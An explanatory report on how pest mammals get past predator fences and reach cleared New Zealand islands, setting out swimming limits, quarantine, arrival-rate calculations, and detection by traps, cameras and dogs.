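Staff deciding whether to go out at midnight to a fallen tree need the chance for the next few hours rather than for a whole day. As a rough guide, suppose that the chance of an animal entering in the next hour, given that none has entered yet, is always the same. Call this rate *h*. The chance that something has entered after *t* hours is then

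*P*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*ht*)

Setting *P*(24) to 0.99 gives *h* = ln(100)/24, or about 0.19 per hour. For the winter estimate of 85%, *h* is about 0.08 per hour.

| Hours the gap stays open | Chance of entry, summer | Chance of entry, winter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 8% |
| 3 | 44% | 21% |
| 4 | 54% | 27% |
| 6 | 68% | 38% |
| 12 | 90% | 61% |
| 24 | 99% | 85% |

On these figures, there is an even chance that a pest will get through a summer breach within about three and a half hours, so an alarm that brings staff in one hour rather than twelve greatly reduces that risk.

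The rate varies over the day, mainly because the pests are nocturnal. If 95% of the day's risk falls in the nine dark hours of a summer night, in line with the share of sightings, the rate is about 0.49 per hour at night and 0.015 by day. A gap open for four hours would then have an 86% chance of letting something in at night and a 6% chance in the daytime. The hole at Zealandia was open at night, when a pest would be likely to get in within a few hours.

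The rate also differs between places. Where many rats live near the fence, one will probably come through early, while a stretch with few rats may go days without an entry. The average chance of entry across all breaches therefore rises faster in the first hours than the table shows, and more slowly later. The weather and the type of damage also affect the rate. A real fallen tree, for example, may leave branches across the fence that a possum can walk along. Connolly called for studies of animals at real breaches.

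Maungatautari's record is better than the table suggests. Its 12 serious faults led to only three recorded invasions, two by rats and one by a mouse, and staff removed the animals each time. In all three cases, the fence went unrepaired for 6 to 24 hours. When the surveillance system alerted staff and they arrived in under three hours, they found no sign that anything had entered.

Day and MacGibbon conclude that a quick response prevents reinvasion. The record supports this but is too short to confirm it. If the other nine gaps had all been open for three hours, the chance that nothing entered any of them would be about 12% at the winter rate and less than 1% at the summer rate. Staff may have closed many of the gaps sooner or in daylight, and animals may have come in unnoticed.

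Some invaders may have left again. In 2006, Innes, Watts and colleagues released six radio-tagged male ship rats, one at a time, just inside the fence of a pest-free enclosure, next to where each had been living outside (*Behaviour of invader ship rats behind fences at Maungatautari*). Four went back over the fence to their old ranges, two within 24 hours. The hood faces outwards, so it does little to hold an animal in. The other two stayed until poison killed them, after 8 and 31 days. All six travelled along the top of the fence at some point, and only three left footprints in the tracking tunnels. These rats had ranges nearby to return to. A young rat looking for somewhere to live, or a pregnant female, might behave quite differently.

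### Tāwharanui and the open ends of a peninsula fence

At Tāwharanui, up to 60 m of beach lies open beyond each end of the fence at low tide. Managers considered running the fence out into the sea, but storm waves and shifting sand would have damaged it, and repairs would have been expensive. Coastal planning rules also discouraged this, and the site is a public park where people expect to walk along the beach. Instead, the builders curled each end of the fence into a spiral to turn back or hold animals, and managers put traps and poison outside to reduce the number of pests that reach the fence.

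The managers poisoned and trapped ten pest species in 2004 and eradicated all but mice, rabbits and hedgehogs. Over the next five years, all seven eradicated species except the ferret turned up again.

| Species | Incidents, 2005–2010 | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | more than 50 | at least 4 |
| Possum | at least 3 | 9 |
| Weasel | 4 | 4 |
| Stoat | 2 | 2 |
| Norway rat | 6 | 10 |
| Ship rat | at least 6 | at least 47 |
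| Rat, species unknown | 4 | 7 |

The managers could not prove how any particular animal had arrived. They thought the beach was the most likely route, and footprints in the sand showed that mice and rabbits were using it. But the park also has around 160,000 visitors a year, a campground, boats landing on its beaches, and a vehicle gate without a second door, any of which could let in a rat. The large number of cat incidents may be due to a few cats that kept returning.

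Most incursions involved one animal or a few, and traps often caught them before anyone knew they were there. But in December 2007, routine tracking found rats in three places, and traps at one of them caught young ship rats, which meant the rats were breeding. Managers had to widen the search area four times, until it covered about 240 ha, nearly half the sanctuary. DNA from 36 dead rats suggested that several rats had got in and bred there. The managers eradicated the rats from Tāwharanui.

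Native animals did well despite this. By about 2010, managers had reintroduced five bird species and two reptiles, and were confident enough to plan a second fenced peninsula at Shakespear, closer to Auckland. Pests keep arriving at Tāwharanui and staff keep removing them, which works as long as staff find each arrival before it breeds.

At Horseshoe Bay on Stewart Island, rats and white-tailed deer also got around the open ends of the fence, and in 2007 builders were altering the ends to stop the rats.

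### What closed fences have kept out

Apart from those two peninsulas, Day and MacGibbon's sites had recorded invasions by mice, rats, possums, a stoat and a cat. Staff removed all of them except the mice, which settled again at Macraes Flat and at Young Nicks Head near Gisborne.

By 2009 New Zealanders had enclosed 28 areas with 113 km of pest fence. Paul Scofield, a zoologist at Canterbury Museum, studied 18 of the fences and argued that nobody had shown that they definitely excluded predators such as stoats and rats, the NZ Herald reported. That is a fair criticism if "definitely" means that no animal ever gets in, because animals had already got into half of the 18 sites that Day and MacGibbon followed. But the animals that got past a closed fence usually arrived in ones and twos after a known fault, whereas predators enter an unfenced forest steadily.

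Mice remain the main exception. On the main part of Maungatautari, they became much more common after managers stopped controlling them in February 2012. Two smaller enclosures within the sanctuary have stayed largely mouse-free apart from a few short-lived invasions, even though mice live right outside their fences. In one check, mice had marked 6 of 15 tracking tunnels at the foot of one of those fences. Predator Free NZ describes Rotokare in Taranaki, which has an 8.2 km fence, as unusual because its managers both removed the mice and kept them out.

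Stoats and weasels are much rarer inside closed fences, but they do sometimes get in, and staff have found weasels inside Zealandia.

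## How pests return, how often, and the quarantine that slows them

Most pests that get past a closed fence come through a gap that staff can find and mend. Pests reach islands by swimming, floating on debris, travelling in boats and cargo, or being released by people. A measure that stops one of these routes may do nothing about the others; searching every bag at the wharf, for example, will not stop a stoat that swims ashore.

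### Swimming

Managers long underestimated how far pests could swim. They inferred each species' limit from the islands where it lived. *Review of rat invasion biology* (Russell, Towns and Clout, 2008) reports that this gave a limit for Norway rats of 300 m, or up to 600 m in warmer water. Managers of the Noises therefore mistook returning rats for survivors of the poison. They had ruled out boats, and Rakino, a rat-infested island a little over 2 km away, seemed too far for a rat to swim from.

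Later records have raised the known limits. Russell and Clout report in *Rodent incursions on New Zealand islands* that Norway rats can comfortably swim 1 km, and occasionally 2 km where mudflats, rocks or the tide help them. Swimming ability varies greatly from rat to rat and is probably learned, so 2 km is a distance for the best swimmers.

| Species | How far it swims | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
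| House mouse | Not known to swim to islands | Recorded arrivals came with stores and equipment |
| Kiore | Probably not far | Only one recorded invasion of an island |
| Ship rat | About 500 m in calm water | Returns to Motutapere and Tawhitinui |
| Norway rat | Often 1 km, occasionally 2 km | Returns to the Noises and other islands |
| Stoat | At least 3 km, perhaps 5 km with some drifting | Stoats found on Rangitoto and Kapiti |

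Estimates of how far a pest can swim have risen most for the stoat. Ecologists generally put its limit at about 1.5 km until people found a stoat on Rangitoto, 3 km offshore, in 2010 and another on Kapiti, 5 km offshore, in 2011 (*Stoats make a splash*, 2013). A University of Waikato team then tested stoats in a flume, a channel in which water flows past the swimmer. *Swimming capabilities of stoats and the threat to inshore sanctuaries* (King, Veale and colleagues, 2014) reports that four of nine animals swam strongly for more than an hour against a current of about 1 km/h. One female swam 1.8 km in nearly two hours without stopping. At her pace the crossing to Rangitoto would take more than three hours, so the test does not prove that a stoat can do it unaided. King and colleagues accept that flume results cannot be conclusive.

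Better evidence comes from where stoats have turned up. *Modelling the distribution of stoats on New Zealand offshore islands* (Veale, Hannaford and colleagues, 2012) compared islands that had ever had stoats with islands that had not. Distance and area accounted for nearly all the difference. The chance that stoats had ever been on an island stayed above 50% out to 1,750 m for an island of 50 ha, and out to 3,000 m for islands of more than 1,000 ha. A large island is a bigger target, and stoats that reach it can live there long enough for somebody to notice them.

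Wharves and settlements had no measurable effect on where stoats occurred, but they do affect where ship rats occur. This would be expected if stoats nearly always reach islands by swimming, while ship rats also arrive on boats. Stoats on the islands off the western Coromandel seem to routinely swim more than a kilometre to look for food.

Managers cannot make an island harder to swim to, so they have to reduce the number of animals that set out. On Coal Island in Fiordland, trappers check about 150 stoat traps up to six times a year, and the island's trust also traps stoats on the mainland opposite before they can cross, according to RNZ's *Restoring Fiordland's 'island lifeboats'*.

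A more thorough answer is to eradicate the population the swimmers come from. Rats re-established on the two main islands of the Noises ten times between 1980 and 2002. In 2002 managers cleared Rakino, the likely source. Bassett, Cook and colleagues (2016), in *Treasure Islands*, reviewed pest arrivals across the Hauraki Gulf, the island-filled waters off Auckland, and their records to 2015 contain no later return to the Noises. They list one rat that swam to Otata in 2005, but researchers had released it on the neighbouring island to test how well they could catch an invader.

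### Logs and birds

Some animals float part of the way. People have seen stoats on drifting wood near the Noises, and the stoat that founded a small family on Kapiti seems to have drifted and swum from the mainland, according to *Unwelcome visitors* (2014). Birds carry a few rats to islands. In 2012 a bird dropped a ship rat on Rangitoto, and a harrier may have carried a Norway rat to Mokoia Island in Lake Rotorua. Both rats were dead when people found them.

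Quarantine does not affect these routes. Managers can only look for the animals once they land, and traps set for swimmers will also catch those that came on a log.

### Boats, stores and cargo

People bring the pests that reach islands far out at sea. Russell and Clout collected records of 42 occasions when rodents reached 27 New Zealand islands without spreading across them. Sixteen involved Norway rats, 14 mice and three ship rats, and in the other nine nobody identified the species of rat. Some of these islands, such as Raoul and those in the Chathams, are 850 to 900 km offshore.

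At least eight of the 42 arrivals came in stores, equipment or hay. On Mangere Island in the Chathams, people unloading equipment from a dinghy found an adult mouse with a nest of young in it. A rat reached Mana Island near Wellington in bales of hay. *Stoats in the Gulf*, an article by the Great Barrier Island environmental trust GBIET, mentions a load of hay as one way a stoat might get there.

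In at least five other cases a rat jumped or swam from a boat, and some of those boats were only moored nearby. In 1999, for example, a rat swam from a moored yacht to Ulva Island, off Stewart Island. Rats also board boats by swimming out to them. In 2001, when rats were unusually numerous around Stewart Island, people saw many swimming to vessels moored 100 to 200 m from shore. Quarantine that covers only boats that land will therefore miss some of the risk.

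Rats were also found on three of DOC's own vessels, the *Hauturu*, the *Jester* and the *Renown*, between 1995 and 2003, according to the review by Russell, Towns and Clout. Norway rats reached Raoul Island from a shipwreck, which no permit or inspection could have prevented.

Ferrets, possums and rabbits seldom swim far, so nearly all of those that reach islands come by boat. Inspections, traps and poison on board, and secure unpacking rooms are used to prevent this. The Alaskan island of St Paul has gone further and expelled two rat-infested ships from its harbour.

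### Deliberate release

People brought most of these mammals to New Zealand on purpose, but deliberate releases onto cleared islands are much harder to document. Earlier reviewers assumed that people must have taken stoats to Rangitoto because they thought the island was too far for stoats to swim to. Veale and colleagues think unrecorded releases are possible, but swimming is enough to explain how stoats reached every island in their analysis.

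Bassett and colleagues list one deliberate reinvasion, which was a scientific experiment. Mice were eradicated from Te Haupa / Saddle Island in 2008, and researchers put mice back in 2009 to study how they spread, then removed them in 2010. Regional councils restrict the movement of several pest species to and among the Gulf's islands, so they have legal grounds to act against someone who brings one. Inspection is a weak defence against someone who deliberately hides an animal. Owners may also bring a cat or a pet rabbit because they see no harm in it, and public campaigns in the Gulf ask visitors to leave their pets at home.

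### The record from the Hauraki Gulf

Pests are hard to keep out of the Gulf. About 1.3 million people live in or around it, and in 2011 the Auckland region had an estimated 13,500 yachts, launches and similar boats, and 75,000 smaller ones. Rangitoto alone gets about 100,000 visitors a year.

Bassett and colleagues list 34 animals intercepted on the Gulf's islands, or on the way to them, between 2001 and 2015, and sort them by the route managers thought each had most likely taken.

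| Species | Swam | Came by boat | Other or unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway rat | 10 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Stoat | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| House mouse | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Ship rat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ferret | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Possum | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rabbit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Otter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 22 | 10 | 2 | 34 |

The otter had escaped from Auckland Zoo and was at large for nearly a month.

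About two-thirds of the arrivals swam, and on some islands all of them did. Motutapere, a 45 ha island off the Coromandel Peninsula, had the most arrivals, with five stoats and a Norway rat, and all six swam. Waimate had three stoats. Tiritiri Matangi also had three arrivals, but it lies 3.4 km out and gets at least 30,000 visitors a year. Traps caught a mouse and a Norway rat there while they were still on boats, and the third animal, another Norway rat, was already dead. Rangitoto had a stoat, a Norway rat and the ship rat that a bird dropped.

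The true number of arrivals was certainly higher. Bassett and colleagues leave out islands where pests arrive so often that managers run a continuous programme, and they think some animals arrived and died unnoticed. Their list also omits some animals that people caught. It has one stoat for Motuoruhi, a 57 ha island near Motutapere, but Veale and colleagues report that trappers there caught five newly arrived stoats in the eight years after they removed the resident stoats. The routes are also partly guesswork, since nobody saw most of these animals arrive.

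### Populations that came back

Intercepting a rat takes managers days or weeks of work, but if a new population starts breeding, they have to repeat the eradication. Clout and Russell (2006), in *The eradication of mammals from New Zealand islands*, counted 218 successful eradications by the end of 2004. They counted at least 19 reinvasions by Norway rats and four by ship rats, and listed the return of stoats to Adele and Maud islands and of cats to Motuihe. They counted a reinvasion only when a new population had established after an eradication that had certainly succeeded.

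Ten of the 19 Norway rat reinvasions were on the two small islands in the Noises. A few badly placed islands can therefore account for much of a national total, so an average across all islands is a poor guide to any one of them.

The later list by Bassett and colleagues covers only the Gulf and has 28 reinvasions, not counting the mouse experiment. Sixteen followed eradications of Norway rats, 11 of ship rats and one of cats. Six of those 11 were on small islands off Great Barrier Island, which still has rats. Managers cleared these small islands in 2008 and 2009, and rats were back on all of them by 2014.

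Bassett and colleagues write that only one incursion in the Gulf since 2000 has led to full reinvasion. This seems to conflict with their own list, which dates 14 reinvasions to 2001 or later. They may have excluded seven on islands where managers expected rats to return and ran a continuing programme, but that would still leave seven on Motutapere, Karamuramu, Pakatoa and the Noises.

### Stoats in Fiordland

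Fiordland, in the far south-west of the South Island, has many islands close to a mainland full of stoats. When the Department of Conservation planned to clear Secretary Island of stoats, it expected some to swim back. It had already begun a study in 2000 to find out how many would, trapping stoats for four years on 20 islands at various distances from the shore. Elliott and colleagues published the results in 2010. Arrivals fell significantly beyond 500 m, where an island could expect about one stoat every ten years, according to Veale and colleagues.

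Resolution Island lies about 550 m offshore and covers 20,800 ha. Stoats first swam there around 1900. DOC began trapping in 2008 with more than 2,500 traps, checked three times a year. By July 2013 it had caught 556 stoats, but some remained. From the trapping records, Anderson, in *Eradication or control to zero density on near-shore islands?*, estimated that 340 stoats lived there when trapping began and that new ones arrived at a rate of 0.71 a year. This is seven times the rate that Elliott and colleagues found for islands at a similar distance. The island's size may explain the difference, since Elliott and colleagues considered only distance.

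On these estimates, breeding by resident stoats was a much bigger problem than immigration on Resolution Island. Only three or four stoats swam there during the five years of trapping. If 340 were there at the beginning, more than 200 of the stoats staff caught must have been born on the island after trapping started.

Anderson also simulated the five years from 2016 and found that the trapping then under way had a 17% chance of keeping the island at "zero density", meaning no stoats except new arrivals that the next round of trapping caught. Halving the number of arrivals raised this to 43%, doubling the attractiveness of the traps raised it to 47%, and adding a fourth trapping session each year raised it to 53%. Only a combination of three improvements raised it to about 90%. Without trapping, the population would return to its original size in two to three years. Managers have since increased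 trap density from one per 9 ha to one per 6 ha and added self-resetting traps, according to Predator Free NZ's *No easy answers, but eradication efforts ongoing for Resolution Island*. They had not yet eradicated the stoats, but kākā, kea and kiwi had increased.

### The chance of an arrival

Managers can turn a count of arrivals into a risk. Let *r* be the average number of arrivals in a year. If arrivals are independent of one another and the rate stays the same, the chance that at least one animal arrives in *T* years is

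*P*(*T*) = 1 − e^(−*rT*)

This has the same form as the formula for a gap in a fence, with years in place of hours. Statisticians call such a series of arrivals a Poisson process. Russell, Towns and Clout make the same assumption for rat invasions worldwide, which reach about six previously rat-free islands or island groups every 20 years.

On Motutapere, trappers removed the resident stoats in 2004 and caught five new ones in the ten years from 2005 to 2014, so *r* is 5/10, or 0.5 a year. The chance of at least one new stoat in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. The table compares Motutapere's rate with the two from Fiordland.

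| Period | Small Fiordland island beyond 500 m (*r* = 0.1) | Motutapere (*r* = 0.5) | Resolution Island (*r* = 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 39% | 51% |
| 2 years | 18% | 63% | 76% |
| 5 years | 39% | 92% | 97% |
| 10 years | 63% | 99% | more than 99% |

Even an island that stoats reach once a decade on average is more likely than not to get one in any ten-year period, so its managers need traps in place all the time.

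Five animals caught in ten years are too few to estimate the rate precisely. That count is consistent with a true rate between about 0.16 and 1.17 a year, which puts the chance of at least one animal in a given year between 15% and 69%.

The calculation for Motutapere also counts only the stoats that people caught. If the traps caught a share *d* of all arrivals, the true rate would be *r*/*d*. If they caught only half, the true rate would be one a year, and the chance of an arrival in any year would be 63%. The traps may well have missed some, because a stoat can visit a small island and leave before it reaches a trap. The rate probably changes from year to year, since more young stoats leave home after a good breeding season.

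### One pregnant female

A single animal usually can't found a population unless it is a pregnant female. Female stoats are nearly always pregnant. Adult males mate with young females that are still in the nest, and the embryos stay dormant for most of a year before they develop. A female that swims to an island in her first summer therefore doesn't need a male to follow her. She gives birth the next spring, and her sons can mate with her and with their sisters.

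This has happened at Maud Island, 900 m offshore. Pregnant stoats have invaded it three times since 1982, and trappers have caught 18 stoats there in all. The first female had seven young, which wiped out the island's saddlebacks. On Kapiti, DNA indicated that three stoats were very likely related. The oldest, a female, was probably the mother of the other two, which were born on the island in 2009.

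Two of the five stoats that reached Motutapere were female, so stoats that could found a population arrived about 0.2 times a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one arriving in ten years is 86%. Traps caught both females. An island of 45 ha may be too small to support stoats for long, but a larger island with the same arrival rate and no traps would very likely have a breeding population within a decade.

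A lone rat is less dangerous in this respect because female rats are not always pregnant. A ship rat that reached Korapuki Island in 1988 was a virgin female. But many females arrive pregnant. The scarred rat that had probably just swum to Goat Island was pregnant, and the three pregnant females that researchers trapped there that autumn carried litters of five, six and eight.

Of the rats and stoats of known sex in the Gulf's record, 12 were male and seven were female. Most arrivals could not have founded a population alone. This gives managers some time, but only if no second animal arrives before they catch the first. Even without breeding, single Norway rats have devastated newly established groups of shore plover.

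### Which refuges pests return to most

Landcare Research ranks types of refuge by how often pest mammals return. Offshore islands have the fewest returns, followed by nearshore islands, ring-fenced sites, fenced peninsulas and unfenced sanctuaries. The risk is never zero, even on remote islands, because visiting boats may carry mammals. Records from individual places fit this ranking.

| Place | Kind of refuge | Recorded arrivals | Average per year |
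|---|---|---|---|
| Tiritiri Matangi | Offshore island, 3.4 km out | 3 between 2001 and 2015, two of them caught on boats | 0.2 |
| Motutapere | Nearshore island, about 500 m out | 6 in ten years | 0.6 |
| Maungatautari | Ring fence | 3 in three years | 1 |
| Tāwharanui | Fenced peninsula | At least 25 incidents in five years, besides more than 50 with cats | 5 without cats |

These places differ greatly in size and in how hard people looked for pests, so the numbers are only a rough guide. The categories also overlap. Ship rats returned to Goat Island, a nearshore island, within about two years of each clearance, and a well-kept ring fence may keep pests out for longer.

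Rats can return quickly to unfenced land. Innes, King and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of grazing on ship rat density in forest fragments*, trapped ship rats in eight patches of forest on Waikato farmland until they found no sign of rats for three nights in a row. The patches averaged 5 ha and lay between 10 and 250 m from other forest. Rats were back in every patch within a month, whether or not a hedge or a line of trees joined it to other forest. The researchers had expected open pasture to slow them down. One patch had no rats in February, but the researchers trapped 15 there from late May.

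A channel 500 m wide does far more to keep pests out than 250 m of grass. Pests also live along the whole length of a boundary across open country. Landcare Research's *Will reinvasion stymie large-scale eradication of invasive mammals in New Zealand?* gives this as one reason clearing large parts of the mainland will be harder than clearing islands.

### What visitors and supply boats go through

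Russell and Clout say quarantine has to work at the point of departure, on the way and on the island. Inspectors and traps have caught rodents at all three stages.

Quarantine for some islands begins with a permit. DOC closes some of its nature reserves to the public, and people who want to land on one must apply first, so DOC can limit how many go and tell them how to pack. On an open island such as Rangitoto, thousands of people arrive by ferry or in their own boats, and the first check is mostly their own responsibility. Signs at the Gulf's public boat ramps and at the islands' entry and exit points ask them to check their boat and gear for a short list of pests. The list began with rodents and ants, and now also includes weed seeds, plague skinks (small Australian lizards) and kauri dieback, a disease that infects New Zealand's giant kauri trees. The signs are part of Treasure Islands,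 a campaign run by DOC and Auckland Council.

Ferry companies, tour operators and other businesses can earn a Pest-free Warrant by taking precautions against pests in their own operations and telling customers about the risk. They can then use the warrant in their advertising. More than 40 organisations held one when Bassett and colleagues wrote. The scheme gives responsibility for these precautions to people who make the same trip every day, whereas a visitor may go once a year. Handlers also take trained dogs onto freight and passenger vessels. In 2011 a dog at Halfmoon Bay Marina in Auckland caught a female ship rat that had come by boat.

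Supplies need more care than people because a mouse can hide in a box of food or a bundle of timber. Staff should unpack stores in a secure area, where they can kill anything that runs out. In 1992 people found a female mouse in packed stores and killed it on the boat to Mana Island, which had recently become free of mice. On Maud Island in 2000, the only sign of a mouse was droppings in equipment inside the lodge. They were green, the colour of poison bait, and trapping found nothing more. Regional rules also control the movement of whole buildings to the Gulf's islands, since a relocated house can carry pests.

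The last stage is a permanent set of traps, bait and tracking devices at the landing place and beyond, with a kit ready in case a pest is found.

### Whether people comply

The best-known figure on compliance comes from a 2012 survey of 597 ferry passengers in the Gulf, in which 70 percent said they had checked their gear, vehicle or vessel for pests. Bassett and colleagues warn that people tend to describe their own behaviour favourably, and the survey did not ask how consistently passengers checked.

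Only 23% of the passengers had heard of the Treasure Islands campaign, so most of those who said they checked must have had another reason. Aucklanders understood the issue better than people from elsewhere, which may mean that repeated exposure to the message works. But nobody surveyed passengers before the campaign began, and later surveys asked different questions, so there is no way to tell whether behaviour has changed. *Biosecurity awareness of ferry passengers travelling to islands in the Hauraki Gulf* (Fraser, Dabb and Graham, 2016) describes a later project in which staff also gauged awareness by talking with passengers, mainly on ferries to Great Barrier and Rakino.

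More worryingly, a survey of businesses in Rodney, a district north of Auckland, found a high incidence of plague skinks and Argentine ants, often on or in goods bound for the Gulf's islands. The riskiest businesses were nurseries, construction firms, holiday parks, yacht clubs and marinas. The survey covered small pests rather than rats, but it suggests that goods can leave for an island without an effective check.

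If a share *c* of visitors check their gear and a check finds a share *e* of the pests, pest arrivals with visitors fall from *r* to *r*(1 − *ce*). If 70% of visitors check and find every pest, 30% of those arrivals continue. If a check finds only half of the pests, 65% continue. At Rangitoto, 70% compliance would still leave about 30,000 visitors a year arriving without checking their gear.

Counting arrivals before and after a campaign would be a better test than asking people, but this can't be done in the Gulf. Managers were clearing islands while the campaign ran, and a new rat is very hard to notice on an island that already has rats. Bassett and colleagues suggest that the comparison might work in places where eradication came some years before the campaign.

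Even perfect quarantine would have stopped at most ten of the 34 arrivals in the Gulf, because most of the rest swam. It would have stopped none of the six on Motutapere. Rats and stoats cannot swim the 600 km from the mainland to Campbell Island, so apart from shipwrecks, the risk there depends almost entirely on what people bring with them.

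## Finding a pest that has got in

No fence or quarantine check stops every animal, so refuge managers have to find each arrival before it breeds. Often they are looking for a single nocturnal animal in hundreds of hectares of forest. Most of their tools come from campaigns against large rat populations and work much less well on a lone animal.

### Why a lone rat is hard to catch

Trappers on the main islands can rely on rats being hungry, because where rats are plentiful they compete for food and will take some risk for peanut butter. A rat that reaches a cleared island has the natural foods to itself. Russell, Beaven and colleagues (2008) point out in *Testing island biosecurity systems for invasive rats* that these foods become more abundant the longer an island stays free of rats. Traps may therefore work less well as a refuge recovers.

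Rats also avoid unfamiliar objects in places they know, which biologists call neophobia. They seem to be more wary of the object than of the food. Rats that the researchers released on islands readily ate peanut butter from tree trunks but avoided traps and detection devices. Neophobia can last for days or weeks, and some rats never lose it during a campaign, according to the review by Russell, Towns and Clout.

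A trap that is already in place when a rat lands is no stranger to it than anything else there, whereas a trap that staff put out a month later is a new object in a place the rat has come to know. This is a good reason to keep devices in place permanently.

Newcomers also move around more than residents. On Ulva Island, released rats stayed near the wharf for two or three days, and then some travelled more than a kilometre. Within a week of a shipwreck, a rat may be well beyond any traps on the landing beach.

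### One rat on Motuhoropapa

If nobody finds rats on an island, its surveillance may be excellent, or rats may not be arriving. To find out which, researchers have to put a rat there. In November 2004 James Russell, then a PhD student at the University of Auckland, and the Department of Conservation released a male Norway rat on Motuhoropapa, a forested 9.5 ha island in the Noises. Russell and colleagues published the result in *Nature* in 2005.

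Researchers followed the rat by radio collar for four weeks, then tried and failed to catch it with traps, bait and trained dogs. After ten weeks they lost the radio signal. Rat droppings then appeared on Otata, another island across about 400 m of open sea, and their DNA matched a sample taken from the rat before its release. A trap baited with fresh penguin meat caught it there 18 weeks after its release, according to Scoop's *Rodent Gives Conservationists Slip for Four Months* (2005).

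The searchers knew the rat was there and where it had landed, and they had a radio signal for ten weeks. Managers dealing with a real incursion have none of this. However, the researchers had already trapped this rat once to collar it, which may have made it warier of traps than a wild arrival would be.

### Sixteen released rats

Between 2001 and 2006, researchers released 16 male Norway rats on three islands, including the one on Motuhoropapa.

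| Island | Area (ha) | Rats | What staff used | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulva | 259 | 9 | 52 snap traps and 17 poison stations, checked monthly | Three trapped or poisoned within a week, one still free after 60 days, one killed by a weka, one drowned, three unaccounted for |
| Goat Island | 9.3 | 2 | Tracking tunnels, wax tags and gnaw sticks, set out about a month after release | One detected but not caught, one found on the mainland |
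| Motuhoropapa | 9.5 | 5 | 17 traps on a 100 m grid, then poison, live traps and dogs | Two trapped within about five days, one poisoned after 27, one died on release, one caught on Otata |

Russell and colleagues set a target of intercepting each rat within 14 days. Of the 13 rats that they count as successfully released, about half were intercepted in that time. The average time to interception was 13.8 days, but the median was 4.5, because a few rats took far longer to intercept. Permanent networks did better than hunts that began after the rat had arrived.

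One rat on Motuhoropapa avoided all 17 traps. It then ate poisoned peanut butter that staff had smeared on tree trunks, and dogs found its body. It had grown from 328 g at release to 441 g when it died 49 days later, so it had plenty of food without the bait. On Ulva, one rat moved into a building and avoided even the extra traps staff put there.

The researchers tested whether a rat's chance of being caught was the same every day. The capture times fitted this pattern when they left out the 2004 rat, but 12 rats are too few for a strong test. If every rat had the same daily chance, the median time would be about 70% of the 13.8-day average, or nearly ten days. The actual median was 4.5 days, which suggests that some rats were easy to catch and others very hard.

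### Traps, tunnels and chew cards

*Detection parameters for managing invasive rats in urban environments* (Mackenzie, Latham and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 study in Wellington that measured how often ship rats use detection devices. Researchers put radio collars on 34 rats, dyed patterns in their fur and pointed cameras at three kinds of device: a bait station without poison, a chew card (corrugated plastic with peanut butter) and a block of scented wax that rats gnaw.

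On an average night, a rat had a 0.38 probability of coming within 30 cm of a device at the centre of its home range. Once there, it had a 0.34 probability of gnawing or entering the device, which gives a nightly detection rate of 0.13. The three devices did about equally well, but the rate for individual rats ranged from 0.04 to 0.22. Mackenzie and colleagues compare their results with two studies of ship rats in forests.

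| Device | Nightly rate at the centre of a rat's range | Chance that a rat uses a device it meets | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snap trap | 0.01 | 4% | Kauri forest near Auckland |
| Cage trap | 0.03 | | Forest near Wellington |
| Chew card, wax tag or bait station | 0.13 | 34% | Wellington suburbs |
| Bait station | 0.29 | 99.8% | Kauri forest near Auckland |
| Tracking tunnel | | 93% | Kauri forest near Auckland |

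Rats near Auckland entered nearly every bait station they met, while rats in Wellington entered about a third. Mackenzie and colleagues could not explain why the difference was so large, so managers should be cautious about using a rate measured elsewhere. All these rats also lived in established populations, and a well-fed newcomer may be harder to detect.

Distance also matters a great deal. In the Wellington model, the nightly rate at a distance *d* from the centre of a rat's range is

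*p*(*d*) = *g* × e^(−*d*²/2*σ*²)

where *g* is the rate at the centre, 0.13, and *σ* is about 25 m. At 50 m the rate is about 0.02. On a 50 m grid, a rat living midway between four devices is 35 m from each, and the chance that at least one detects it is about 18% a night. On a 100 m grid the same rat is 71 m from each device, and the chance falls to about 1%.

Waiheke Island, near Auckland, has 1,700 traps, roughly one per six hectares (RNZ, 2026). Ship rats in Wellington had home ranges of about 1.2 ha, so a similar rat on Waiheke could live its whole life without reaching a trap. The network had still caught 15,816 rats and 259 stoats, so a large catch does not show that a network would detect a single rat. Newly arrived Norway rats travel more widely, and Russell, Towns and Clout advise spreading one or two good devices per hectare over a wide area rather than concentrating them in a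 small one.

Each detection device has a weakness. Large Norway rats can escape from snap traps. Ink in a tracking tunnel lasts more than four months, but no bait stays attractive that long, and insects, birds and lizards cover the cards with prints. Gnaw sticks and wax work only if a rat is hungry enough to try them. On Motuhoropapa, snap traps and gnaw sticks detected Norway rats at high densities but did not detect returning rats until they had established a population. In laboratory tests, fewer than 20% of rats ate a lethal dose of weathered bait when they first encountered it.

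### Cameras that recognise animals

A camera can record an animal that walks past without touching anything, but only if it triggers in time. *Fox on the Run*, a 2025 comparison of three camera models on wild mammals outside New Zealand, found that a control camera missed 8 images of animals, a budget model 192 and an old model 274.

Even a good camera network rarely photographs stoats. *Elusive mustelids* reports that cameras in Denmark, in boxes built for small mustelids, recorded 0.12 to 0.71 stoats per 100 camera-days. At those rates, ten cameras running for a fortnight would have a 15% to 63% chance of photographing a stoat, even where stoats live permanently.

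*Man versus machine* notes that staff often identify an animal weeks or months after a camera photographed it, and that connected cameras with image-recognition software can shorten this delay. Managers of one pest fence in Hawaiʻi put seven such cameras at its gates, at its ends and where it meets cliffs. The software deletes empty pictures, marks animals in the others and emails these to staff in real time, according to *A review of predator exclusion fencing to create mainland islands in Hawaiʻi*.

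New Zealand's Department of Conservation is supporting a trap paired with its own AI camera. The trap is meant for island incursions and for animals that avoid other tools and remain at the end of an eradication. Such software speeds up the response to an animal the camera has photographed, but it cannot help with one that never triggered the camera.

### Dogs

A dog can find a rat that avoids every device. Gsell, Innes and colleagues (2010), in *The success of using trained dogs to locate sparse rodents*, tested two dogs in 63 ha of rodent-free forest at Maungatautari. In 96 trials, the researchers released laboratory rats and mice at places the handlers did not know, followed each animal for 50 to 100 m and caught it again. They then either hid it in a cage at the end of its trail or took it away. The dogs found 87% of the rats and 80% of the mice, with few false alarms, and could cover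 30 to 40 ha of steep forest in six hours.

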